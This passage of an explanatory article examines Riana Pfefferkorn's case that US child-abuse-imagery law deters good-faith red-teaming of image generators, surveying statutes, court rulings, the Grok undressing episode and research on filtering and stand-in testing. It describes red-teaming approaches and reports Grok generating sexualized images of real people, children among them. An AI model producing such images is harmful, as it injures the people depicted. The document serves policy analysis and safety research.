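# Riana Pfefferkorn on the legal risks of testing AI models for child sexual abuse imagery

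## Who Riana Pfefferkorn is and what the argument is about

Riana Pfefferkorn is a technology lawyer and a policy fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Her work includes research on AI-generated sexual images of children, and since 2025 she has argued that US law hinders people trying to prevent them.

Governments and the public expect the companies that build image generators to make sure their models cannot produce sexual images of children. The most direct way to check a model is to try to make it produce them. But federal law punishes people who produce or possess such images, with no exception for research or testing. An engineer who tries this to fix the model therefore risks prosecution under the same statutes as a user who wants the images. Pfefferkorn concludes that Congress should protect engineers who do this testing.

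The material in question is child sexual abuse material, or CSAM: pictures and videos that show a person under eighteen in sexually explicit conduct. US statutes still call it "child pornography", a term that people who work on the problem now mostly avoid. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that someone has made or altered with a generative AI model, whether or not it shows a real child. (The difference matters in court, because the US Constitution protects some images of children who do not exist.)

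The protection Pfefferkorn has in mind is a safe harbor, a legal rule that shields people from liability for defined conduct if they meet set conditions. US copyright law already has one, and Pfefferkorn has written on the blog Techdirt that nearly every online platform has a procedure for taking down pirated uploads in order to qualify for it. A safe harbor for testing would offer a similar bargain to good-faith testers, people who test a model to make it safer and have no wish to obtain or spread the imagery.

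Pfefferkorn's background is in internet law and cybersecurity. According to her biography, Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*, she worked in internet litigation at the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati before moving to Stanford in 2015. There she worked on surveillance and cybersecurity at the Center for Internet and Society, then became a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied the abuse of online platforms. She joined HAI in the summer of 2024. For 2026-2027 she is also a non-resident fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organization. Her earlier research includes a study of how platforms report child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports.

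### Why developers test before release

Red-teaming means testing a model by acting as a malicious user would, to find its weaknesses and fix them. For example, an airline that plans to offer a chatbot for booking questions needs to make sure it never tells one passenger where another is flying. Before the launch, the airline pays a few people to pose as strangers and try to get a passenger's itinerary from the chatbot. Whenever they succeed, they record how, the engineers change the system, and the testers try again.

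The airline can do this safely because it can fill the system with invented passengers, so nobody loses privacy when the chatbot fails. A tester who checks an image model for CSAM has no such substitute. If the model fails, it produces a new image that may be illegal. Even an attempt that produces nothing carries some risk. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, an episode of the Tech Policy Press podcast, that a person who prompts a model this way is "technically" requesting the production of child pornography.

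Filters that block illegal images as a model produces them are worth having, but they have limits as a substitute for testing the model. The best ones, such as the widely used PhotoDNA, work by recognizing known images, so they can't catch one that a model has just made. Other software, called classifiers, tries to judge images it has never encountered. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that platform staff are largely happy with these classifiers, though she regards detecting new material as a separate and harder problem. Filters also work only on copies of a model that run with them. "Nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, mostly rely on an open-source image model that anyone can download, and the original developer can't filter their output.

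Cleaning the training data also does not settle whether a model can produce child sexual abuse imagery. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, suggests that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can combine the two, so an obvious precaution would be to remove one or the other from the data. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports results on this from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Redmiles and her colleagues automatically filtered out about 94 percent of the training images for a given concept, such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. The work is preliminary, and a picture of a child in glasses is very different from abuse imagery, but the results suggest that nobody can tell from a partly cleaned data set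 what the finished model will be able to generate. Models also sometimes generate explicit pictures that no one asked for.

So someone has to check what a model produces, preferably before it reaches millions of users. Many companies have accepted this in principle. Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai were among those that committed in 2024 to child-safety principles from Thorn, which Mithani notes include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), an industry guide, warns that a rising count of harmful outputs in these tests may mean only that a company has tested more widely or become better at detection.

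### From a law paper to a call on Congress

Before she turned to testing, Pfefferkorn wrote about AI-generated CSAM itself. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published her first long paper on the subject, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, in February 2024. It followed work by David Thiel, a colleague at the Internet Observatory, on the first realistic AI-generated CSAM. Pfefferkorn wanted to know which of these images the government may constitutionally ban, and how the rest of the system would handle them. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, she concludes that the First Amendment protects only some of the material, but that platforms will report all of it to a clearinghouse that was already receiving more than 30 million reports a year.

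The paper does not discuss red-teaming. Pfefferkorn treats what the makers of image models might do as beyond its scope, and she raises the idea of a safe harbor only for platforms that don't report an image because they honestly believe it shows no real child. Two passages do point toward the later argument. In one, she observes that possessing CSAM, unlike possessing most imagery, is a crime with only narrow exceptions for bodies such as NCMEC, so even research into detecting AI-generated CSAM might need government approval.

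The other passage concerns LAION-5B, a data set popular for training image models. Thiel had found that it contained links to at least 1,000 known instances of CSAM, and many people had downloaded copies without knowing this. Pfefferkorn was proposing a new offense for people who knowingly trade in models trained on abuse images, and she insisted that Congress draft it to exclude those who neither knew nor had reason to know. A year later, she raised the same concern about a law catching the wrong people when she wrote about testers.

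Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025, including educators, platform staff, police, legislators and victims. They published their report in late May 2025. Much of it is about how schools respond when students use nudify apps on one another, which was also the headline topic of 404 Media's article on the report's release, *No One Knows How to Deal With 'Student-on-Student' AI CSAM*. The last finding in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary, *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, is that legal risk is holding back red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies.

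Mithani, who interviewed Pfefferkorn for Tech Policy Press in September 2025, refers to "July's report", but the report with the finding about red-teaming came out in May. The July publication is a policy brief in which Stanford HAI draws on the same interviews to advise schools.

In the September interview, Pfefferkorn told Mithani that the most useful thing the federal government could do was pass a narrow safe harbor, so that companies could test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She said testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that people who misuse the models aren't restricted in the same way. She used the same image on television four months later, when many more people were paying attention.

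### The Grok episode

On December 24, 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, could now edit images and video. Users of X, Musk's social network, began asking it to show people in ordinary photographs, some of them children, in bikinis or less, and Grok often produced the images. Reuters journalists counted 102 such requests on X in ten minutes and, according to Hendrix, estimated that about one in five succeeded. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

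*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of CSAM images from Grok at no fewer than 23,000. That label may not fit all of them, since a picture can be sexualized without being illegal, and Pfefferkorn acknowledged at the time that many of the Grok images might not be illegal.

The company responded slowly. On January 8 it limited some image requests to paying users. The following week X said it would block Grok from making pictures of people in revealing clothing where such pictures are illegal, but the separate Grok Imagine app kept generating explicit images, according to Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS NewsHour. By January 16 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had banned the chatbot, and Britain and Canada had opened investigations.

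Pfefferkorn spoke or wrote about the affair three times in two weeks. In the podcast with Hendrix, published on January 4, the argument about testing takes up a few minutes of a long conversation on victims, platforms and prosecutors. It was the main subject of her January 12 op-ed in the New York Times, *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), which called on Congress to hold immediate hearings about Grok and to start work on a safe harbor. Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) quotes her comparison with computer security, where the Justice Department began to protect good-faith researchers only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. She wrote that "we cannot afford years of government inaction again."

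Four days later, on PBS, Liz Landers read the headline back to her and asked what the easy solution was. "Well, I'm not sure that it's as easy as the headline suggests," Pfefferkorn replied, before making the case for a safe harbor. She had already explained in the interview that good safeguards are hard to build because users keep finding ways around them. A safe harbor would let developers look for weaknesses in their safeguards, but they would still have to fix the ones they found.

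Grok brought the argument a large audience, but it is an awkward example, because the argument is about companies that would test more if they were less afraid of prosecution, and it is far from clear that xAI was one. Pfefferkorn told Landers and colleagues that she had no view of Grok's internal safety systems, and she described xAI to Hendrix as a possible outlier among the large platforms. She also mentioned that Business Insider had spoken, months before, to about a dozen people who trained the chatbot and had come across many requests for AI-generated CSAM. The company therefore hardly needed red-teamers to learn that users would try to generate it. Similarly, Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but objects that xAI may not be much interested in a safer model. If so, fear of prosecution explains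 little of what happened with Grok, and a safe harbor would have done little to prevent it.

Eleven months later, the main European inquiries appear to be unfinished. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in mid-October. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and on December 3 Vergnolle still described the case as a test of whether regulators can enforce that law at all. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week.

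In the United States the consequences have come mostly through the courts. Techdirt reports that police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X itself reported them to NCMEC, and that by July xAI was suing one of its users while victims were suing xAI. The victims' class action grew that month and names both xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and Stability AI, another maker of image generators, according to Huo (2026) in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a survivor of childhood abuse filed another suit in late August, alleging that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training.

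Pfefferkorn's public statements on testing seem to cluster in January; the PBS interview was still at the top of HAI's list of her media work in May. Others have since taken up the subject. Thaker, Simpson and colleagues (2026), from Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, argued in July that the usual methods of AI safety rely on a freedom to handle data and run tests that does not exist for CSAM. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to create a safe harbor for good-faith CSAM prevention. Elsewhere it says without qualification that red-teaming a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal. This goes further than Pfefferkorn, who speaks of legal risk and concluded in her 2024 paper that some wholly computer-generated images are protected speech.

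## How US law reaches a good-faith tester

OpenAI describes this kind of testing as illegal, while Pfefferkorn describes it as legally risky. Which description is right depends mostly on what the model produces. Suppose an engineer at a company that has built an image generator tests whether it will make sexual images of children by asking it for one. If the model produces an image, it appears on her screen, the test software saves a copy, and she sends that copy to the colleague who maintains the safety filter.

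Three sections of Title 18 of the US Code, the main body of federal criminal law, are relevant. Section 2251 makes it a crime to use a minor in sexually explicit conduct, or to persuade or coerce a minor into it, in order to make a picture of it. Section 2252A mainly covers handling existing "child pornography", such as receiving, distributing or possessing it. Section 1466A is an obscenity law for images of minors that covers producing, distributing or possessing them. The prison terms below are for someone with no relevant prior conviction.

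| What the tester does | Offense that could apply | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an image | Attempting to produce or receive an obscene image of a minor, § 1466A(a) | 5 to 20 years |
| | Soliciting CSAM, § 2252A(a)(3)(B) | 5 to 20 years |
| | Attempting to use a minor to produce CSAM, § 2251 | 15 to 30 years |
| Receives it | Receiving CSAM, § 2252A(a)(2), or producing or receiving an obscene image, § 1466A(a) | 5 to 20 years |
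| Stores it | Possession, § 2252A(a)(5) or § 1466A(b) | Up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is prepubescent or under 12 |
| Sends it to a colleague | Distribution, § 2252A(a)(2) or § 1466A(a) | 5 to 20 years |
| | Distributing a morphed image, § 2252A(a)(7) | Up to 15 years |

Each section punishes an attempt as heavily as the completed crime. Receipt carries a minimum sentence but possession does not, so the tester risks a harsher sentence for receiving an image than for storing it.

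The longest prison sentence in the table, under Section 2251, is also the least likely. That section covers involving a child in sexual conduct, which a person who types a request into a model has not done. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that the tester also possesses whatever the model returns, and that claim is straightforward. Her description of the prompt as a request for production is harder to apply, because no federal offense has quite that name and prosecutors would have to show that the request amounts to solicitation or attempt.

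### Knowledge and motive

In her 2024 paper, Pfefferkorn describes knowingly possessing, receiving or distributing photographic CSAM as "tantamount to a strict liability offense". She was drawing a contrast with obscenity cases, in which the jury also has to weigh the character of the work. In a CSAM case, the defense has little left to argue once the prosecution has shown knowledge. Prosecutors must still prove that the accused knew what sort of image it was, whereas a true strict-liability crime requires no guilty state of mind. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), a case under a neighboring section, the Supreme Court held that this includes knowing that the person shown is a minor. Someone who opens a mislabeled file by accident has not committed the crime.

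Prosecutors could easily prove that a tester acted knowingly, since she asked for the image and logged the result. Her reason for asking is not an element of the crime. A judge could consider it at sentencing, but the five-year minimum for receipt or distribution would limit any leniency. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment gave no defense to a journalist who said he had traded CSAM online as research for a story.

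### If the model refuses

When the model refuses, it produces no image for the tester to receive, store or send, so any legal risk comes from the request. Congress wrote the solicitation offense with people who trade images in mind. It covers someone who asks for material in a way that reflects a belief that it shows an actual minor or is an obscene image of a minor, even if the material does not exist. It is an open question whether a person can solicit software.

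Attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it. Typing the request may well count as that step. The tester can argue that she lacked the intention because she hoped the model would refuse. A prosecutor could reply that she meant to produce the image if the model complied, since she was testing whether it would. Her argument is decent if the model has refused every request so far. It is weaker if she continues after some requests have succeeded, because by then she has a good idea of what the model will produce.

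### If the model returns a fully virtual image

A fully virtual image is a computer-made image that depicts no real child. Whether it counts as child pornography depends on the definition in section 2256(8). That definition covers pictures whose production involved a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, computer-generated images "indistinguishable" from a picture of a real minor in such conduct, and images created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in it.

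The term "sexually explicit conduct" has unclear limits. It includes the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals or pubic area. *Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, a Stanford lecture (Stamos, 2026), lists six factors that judges and juries use to decide what is lascivious, including the pose, the setting and how much the child is wearing. No single factor is decisive, and courts apply them differently. A tester who asks for something short of a sex act may not be able to tell whether the result is illegal.

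Congress chose the word "indistinguishable" in its second attempt to ban virtual images. A 1996 law covered any image that "appears to be" of a minor, and the Supreme Court struck that wording down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court had allowed bans on real CSAM for twenty years because making it harms a child and circulating it harms the child again. The majority reasoned that a fully virtual image involves no such victim. The Court also rejected the government's arguments that these images might still encourage abusers, help them groom children, feed the market for real CSAM and make real cases harder to prove.

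Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see a meaningful difference between the two phrases. When she wrote in 2024, no court had ruled on whether the new wording is constitutional, probably because computer-generated images had rarely been realistic enough for anyone to need it. So the tester's photorealistic image fits the wording of section 2252A, but a prosecutor who charged her under it would risk the courts striking down that wording too.

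Prosecutors have a stronger legal basis under Section 1466A, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, regardless of who appears in it, and the section applies whether or not the minor exists. A jury uses the test in *Miller v. California* (1973) to decide whether an image is obscene. Taken as a whole, the image must appeal to a prurient interest by community standards and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. It must also show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.

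Most sexually explicit images of children will meet that test. Pfefferkorn found two appeals court rulings that point to possible exceptions. One suggested that the law might not reach images of consenting, older-looking teenagers in inoffensive acts, and the other reversed a conviction over a simple drawing of an adolescent. But an image can be obscene without looking real. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court in March to review their client Eddie Seaton's conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon that showed no real person.

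For two decades prosecutors rarely used section 1466A. In December 2023, Pfefferkorn searched for cases citing it and found 138, compared with 7,475 for section 2252A. Generative AI seems to be changing that. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that by January 2026 she had seen the Justice Department use obscenity law in at least half a dozen cases over fully virtual AI images.

The tester could argue that her image has scientific value because she made it to learn how a model behaves. That argument has some merit, but she would have to make it at her own criminal trial and persuade the jury to treat the whole test as the "work", even though the charge concerns one picture.

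The tester also can't be sure that a court would treat the image as fully virtual. Pfefferkorn argues that if a model learned from photographs of real abuse, its output depends on harm to those children and probably loses constitutional protection, even when nobody in the picture is recognizable. That was a prediction about how courts would reason, but it has mattered in practice since links to CSAM were found in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image models. The tester can't tell from a finished image what the model learned from.

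OpenAI's statement therefore does not hold in every case. But the tester learns which kind of image she has made only after making it.

### What *Anderegg* changed

The most important ruling since the 2024 paper concerns possession. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that the government could not prosecute Anderegg for possessing obscene, fully virtual images in his own home. The government says Anderegg, a software engineer, generated hundreds of images of young children on his laptop and sent at least one to a minor on Instagram.

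The court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects a person's right to possess obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to extend that right to images of real children, because banning possession helps protect the children in them. Prosecutors conceded that no real child appears in Anderegg's images. The Supreme Court had rejected their remaining arguments in 2002, which concerned grooming, demand for real CSAM and the difficulty of telling real images from generated ones, and the court considered itself bound by that decision. Pfefferkorn had identified a nearly identical situation, in which someone generates obscene virtual images at home, as the closest constitutional question about private possession.

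The ruling gives a company tester very little protection. It covers possession at home, so it doesn't protect an engineer who stores test results on her employer's servers. Even if she works from home, prosecutors could charge her with producing or receiving the image. Anderegg still faces charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

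It may not last, either. Two of the three judges signed a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance now that generated images can pass for photographs (reprinted with the opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) also wants the Court to clarify the law. If the justices take up the question, they could widen the protection for virtual images or remove much of it.

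### If the model returns a morphed image

A morphed image is a sexual image made by altering a picture of a real, identifiable child. OpenAI's flat statement is close to right for these images. The Supreme Court left them out of its 2002 decision, remarking that they "implicate the interests of real children". Pfefferkorn reports that several federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect them. No one has to abuse a child to make such an image, but it damages the reputation, privacy and emotional health of the child it shows. The Eighth Circuit, the exception, treated some morphed images as protected speech but still upheld the conviction before it because of the harm that distribution does to the child.

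Sending the image to a colleague is distribution in the ordinary sense of the word, and a morphed image doesn't have to be photorealistic for the offense to apply. Whether storing it is a crime is more contested. Pfefferkorn relies on a 2009 history by the US Sentencing Commission to read section 2252A as leaving out simple possession of morphed images. That reading is doubtful because the possession offense applies to everything in the section 2256(8) definition, which includes morphed images. Two of the appeals court cases she cites to show that the First Amendment doesn't protect these images, *United States v. Hotaling* and *United States v. Mecham*, were possession cases, and the convictions stood. A careful tester would assume that keeping the file is a crime.

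Someone who tests a model with text alone runs less risk of producing a morphed image, though the model could still generate a recognizable real child. Image editors such as Grok's are harder to test safely because a realistic test starts with a photograph. The definition of an identifiable minor includes a recognizable person "whose image as a minor was used" to make the picture, and by that wording even the tester's own childhood photo would count.

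### Why the existing defenses don't fit

Pfefferkorn is right that the law has no exception for research or testing. The statutes do provide a few affirmative defenses, which are grounds for acquittal that the accused must raise and prove after being charged. The most relevant to a tester is in section 2252A(d), and section 1466A(e) has a matching version for obscene images. This defense protects a person who possessed fewer than three images and who, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. The person must also not have kept the images or let anyone else see them.

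This defense suits someone who stumbles on an illegal image and gets rid of it. A tester who produced a single image and deleted it immediately might also be able to use the defense, but only against a charge of possession, not one of receiving, producing or distributing the image.

Repeated testing also violates the defense's other conditions. A model that fails one request in a hundred will produce about ten illegal images in a thousand requests. Engineers often want to keep the illegal images to check whether a fix has worked, and the person who finds a weakness is often not the person who can repair it. If the tester sends an image to her colleague, she loses the defense and commits the more serious offense of distribution.

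Section 2252A(c) provides a different defense, for images made without using an actual minor. It covers fully virtual images but not morphed ones, and it does not apply to obscenity charges under section 1466A, which are the ones prosecutors have been bringing. It also adds less protection than it appears to because, as Pfefferkorn notes, courts already require the government to prove that the child is real. Some states have written testing exceptions into their own laws, but those exceptions don't apply to federal crimes.

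### The company's position

The engineer's employer could also be criminally liable. Federal law generally holds a corporation responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. A tester's work meets the second condition because it benefits the company. Section 230, which protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post, would not help the employer because it does not limit federal criminal law, as Pfefferkorn pointed out to Hendrix. Its exception for criminal law expressly mentions the child pornography statutes.

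The company may also have to report what the test produced. Section 2258A requires online service providers to report to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible" once they have actual knowledge of an apparent CSAM offense. This duty fits users' uploads more naturally than a company's own experiments, and it is unclear whether it covers an image that an employee generates on an internal system. If it does, the company would have to report its own employee. The duty does not extend to obscenity offenses under section 1466A, so the company would not need to report an obvious cartoon, but it might need to report a photorealistic image.

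Pfefferkorn explains that platforms usually report anything doubtful because a mistaken report carries almost no legal risk, while a provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces heavy fines. Since 2024, these can reach $850,000 for a first failure by the largest companies. Reporting is riskier for a company whose own employee made the image. It also obliges the company to preserve the material for a year, which is hard to reconcile with a defense that depends on not keeping it.

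### Known prosecutions

No good-faith tester of an AI model is publicly known to have faced federal charges. Pfefferkorn expected prosecutors to bring such cases sparingly, because the forensic work is expensive, the constitutional questions are difficult and images of real abuse deserve priority.

The closest precedent is *Doe v. Boland* (2012). In 2004 Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness for people accused of CSAM offenses, altered stock photographs of two real girls into sexual images to show courts how convincing such a fake could be. Federal prosecutors did not bring him to trial, but he signed an agreement admitting that he had broken the law. The girls' representatives then sued, and the Sixth Circuit upheld damages of $300,000. Boland could have made his point without using real children, and a tester can also avoid using them by staying with fully virtual images. But the judges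 found no exception that covered Boland, even though he had made the pictures as evidence for a court and had shown them there openly.

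## What the fear of prosecution does to testing

Although there is no known case against a good-faith tester, companies and their employees worry enough about prosecution to change what they test. The main evidence is *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a May 2025 Stanford report by Pfefferkorn, Shelby Grossman and Sunny Liu. Its 52 interviewees, most of them in the United States, included nine employees of nongovernmental organizations, eight staff at online platforms, eight groups that provide online training for schools, seven academics and six current or former police officers. The rest were legislators and their aides, NCMEC staff, victims and a few others.

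Only the platform staff were likely to know firsthand how companies test their models, and not all of them worked on AI. Pfefferkorn includes AI companies among the platforms without giving them a separate total, and in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) she mentions only "some AI companies". The researchers also tried and failed to interview vendors of red-teaming services. Those vendors would probably have known what clients ask for and which jobs vendors turn down.

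The report's finding that legal risk hinders red-teaming therefore rests on a small part of the interviews. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), the July position paper from Carnegie Mellon and Thorn, cites the report as evidence that some developers avoid such testing entirely. A handful of interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is.

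Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that individual employees don't want to go to prison for doing their jobs, while companies worry about legal liability and bad publicity. An employee's fear can stop a test even if her employer is willing to take the risk, since the company can pay for her lawyer but she would have to serve any prison sentence herself. Changing the criminal law would not remove the fear of bad publicity, because a company that tests thoroughly will find failures, and the headlines may leave out that they came from a test.

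Tech Coalition has been trying to reduce that second problem. In its guide, the group treats reporting illegal test images to NCMEC as mandatory for companies, although the statute is less clear. It has also written a template for these reports, which explains that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind. The template suggests that some companies' tests already produce reportable images, intentionally or not.

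### Testing with stand-ins

A tester can lawfully ask a model for a clothed child and, separately, for a nude adult. If the model can produce both, the company should assume that it can combine them. This test is quick and safe, but it doesn't reveal much. Nearly any general-purpose image generator can draw a child, so a company that also allows adult nudity knows the answer in advance. The company still has to find out how often its safeguards fail when a user tries to combine the two.

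Small failure rates matter because users can keep trying. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. If one request succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent requests succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of one in a hundred, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting the image, and one who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance. To measure *r* for CSAM directly, someone would have to make the requests and check the results, which the law discourages.

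Researchers therefore measure *r* for something harmless. Kale and colleagues trained small image models on 4,000 photographs of people with black hair and no glasses, plus a varying number of people with glasses and some other hair color, so no training picture showed black hair and glasses together. When they steered the model toward that combination, it appeared about 9 percent of the time with only 64 pictures of glasses and 27 percent of the time with 250. In a similar experiment with blond hair and no steering, even 750 pictures of glasses produced the combination in only about 0.1 percent of images. A company that looks only at what its model tends to produce can therefore badly underestimate what a determined user could get from it.

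Nobody can be sure how well stand-ins match the real thing, either. Kale and colleagues point out that red-teamers' prompts may not resemble what offenders type, and that the field has no standard set of test material for CSAM because holding one would be illegal. Tech Coalition also accepts that legal limits narrow what testers can learn, but says lawful testing still gives "meaningful insight" into where safeguards fail.

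### Cleaning the training data

If a company could be sure that its model had never learned what a child looks like, it would have much less need to test. Elissa Redmiles's preliminary results suggested that this would be hard to achieve. Redmiles and her colleagues have since published the full study, with Ana-Maria Creţu as first author.

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated methods for finding children in image collections. The best caught 94 percent of them, so it would miss millions of pictures in a data set of billions. The team then trained image models from scratch on filtered data. As a legal and ethical substitute for CSAM, they used images of children wearing glasses, and asked people to judge whether the models' outputs showed one.

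Filtering helped somewhat. Users needed more requests to get the picture, and the children in it looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. But users still had a high probability of getting one within twelve requests. The authors conclude that filtering gives no protection for a model that anyone can download, because a user can train the model further and teach it what the filter removed, even if the filter was perfect. Filtering also made the models worse at harmless tasks, such as drawing a playground, or a young woman when the user asked for a "mother".

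The other option is to remove adult sexual material. Thorn (2025) recommends a version of this, advising developers to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in their training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used image model, left out the images that a classifier had scored as most explicit, but Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers still got explicit pictures from it. Creţu and colleagues also describe one attempt that seems to have worked, in which a team removed every person from the data and then couldn't get the model to draw people. Few customers would want an image generator with that limitation. Many companies would also be reluctant to give up nudity, because explicit content is one of the major uses of generative AI, as Pfefferkorn told Hendrix.

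The study is good evidence that a company can't skip testing just because it has filtered its data, but weaker evidence about how easily today's commercial generators would produce CSAM. The researchers used the design of Stable Diffusion 1, an older model that offenders favor, and tested their model without the filters and refusals a company would add. They chose glasses partly for legal reasons, so the law that makes companies cautious also limits what researchers can establish about alternatives to testing.

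### Relying on authorized partners

Some organizations can lawfully handle CSAM, so a developer might ask one of them to run the test. But no group in the United States clearly has both the legal permission and the expertise to do it. Kale and colleagues explain that hotlines such as NCMEC may hold the material and train detection software on it, but may not generate it, so they can't check what an image model will produce. Police may generate it but often lack the money or the technical expertise. Developers have the expertise but lack permission.

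Thorn has worked through partners, mostly to build software that detects CSAM. When one of its detection models performs badly, its engineers can't look at the images the model got wrong. They have to wait for feedback from a partner that is allowed to store and review them. David Rust-Smith, a senior machine learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that this "limits the velocity" of the work. A company that tests an image generator would face the same delay in each round of fixes, even if it found a partner that could generate the images.

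Rust-Smith also said that Thorn would do more red-teaming and research on particular models if it could, "but we don't", because its staff can't tell which parts are legally risky. This is probably the most direct evidence that fear of the law stops useful work. Rust-Smith is a named engineer describing research his own organization has decided not to do, and Thorn has no image generator whose reputation it needs to protect. His complaint is about uncertainty, so an absence of prosecutions would do little to address it.

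### What companies disclose

Thorn advises developers to red-team thoroughly and to test for prompts that generate CSAM, and it counts red-teaming among the most important precautions they can take. Few of the companies that signed its Safety by Design principles have described their testing. In a typical statement, *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the video-generator company Runway promises thorough testing before release "to the extent legally permissible" but doesn't explain where it thinks the legal limit lies. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material but gave no details of their methods.

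Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Five, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's risks and tests. Among the other nine, only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora video models reported any evaluation for CSAM. The researchers caution that a company may have safeguards it hasn't documented, and fear of the law is one possible reason for not disclosing tests.

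OpenAI takes an unusually strict view of the law. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, it complains that the ban on red-teaming with CSAM makes it harder to check its safeguards thoroughly. It still found something to test and report in the Sora cards. Google works under the same US law, but the cards for its Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 models mention no evaluation of this kind. The law therefore can't explain all the differences between companies, at least in what they publish.

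### How much the law explains

The US government had noticed the problem before the Stanford interviews were published. A report commissioned under one of President Biden's executive orders called for more research into red-teaming for CSAM and, according to Mithani, noted the legal barriers to it. Companies, a child-safety nonprofit, academics and federal officials have all described the same obstacle, but their accounts are not fully independent. Kale and colleagues, several of whom work at Thorn, rely on the Stanford report for their claim that some developers avoid testing.

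Fear of prosecution probably prevents some testing. The interviews can't show how much safer the models would be without that fear, because the people interviewed could say what held them back but not what they would have found. Companies also have an interest in blaming the law, since it is a more respectable reason for skipping a test than cost or a launch date. There is less reason to doubt the employees who are afraid of prison, and hardly any to doubt Thorn.

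Some obstacles would remain even if the legal risk disappeared. Looking at abuse imagery can cause lasting trauma, including PTSD. Automated testing reduces this exposure but doesn't replace human testers. Kale and colleagues also report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models. Test results could lead a developer not to release such a model, but testing can't make copies already downloaded any safer. Pfefferkorn's case is strongest for generators that companies run on their own servers. She told Mithani that tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, which is a good reason to make them as safe as possible even if dedicated offenders go elsewhere.

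A harder problem is that a company may not want to restrict its model much, a concern Nick Heer raised about xAI in Pixel Envy. He doubts that anyone at xAI would defend CSAM, but the company promotes Grok as "unfiltered", and he suspects it would tolerate almost anything short of CSAM. Heer also complains that the industry often uses the term "red-teaming" for work it outsources to contractors in developing countries.

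The Grok episode supports him. Many of the people whom users undressed in images with Grok were adults, and the CSAM statutes don't prevent a company from testing its image editor on photographs of consenting adults. That test would have shown xAI that Grok would remove the clothes from a photograph of a real person. It would not have shown how Grok handled pictures of children, but it would have given the company a good reason to restrict the feature before releasing it.

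Pfefferkorn doesn't think the law excuses this. In the op-ed that Heer quotes, she writes that companies like xAI "can and should do more", both to prevent illegal images and to respond quickly when their models misbehave. Companies don't need legal protection to respond quickly. Fear of prosecution probably does the most harm at more cautious companies, where a lawyer's doubts can stop a test that the engineers want to run.

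## The proposed safe harbor and the other ways to permit testing

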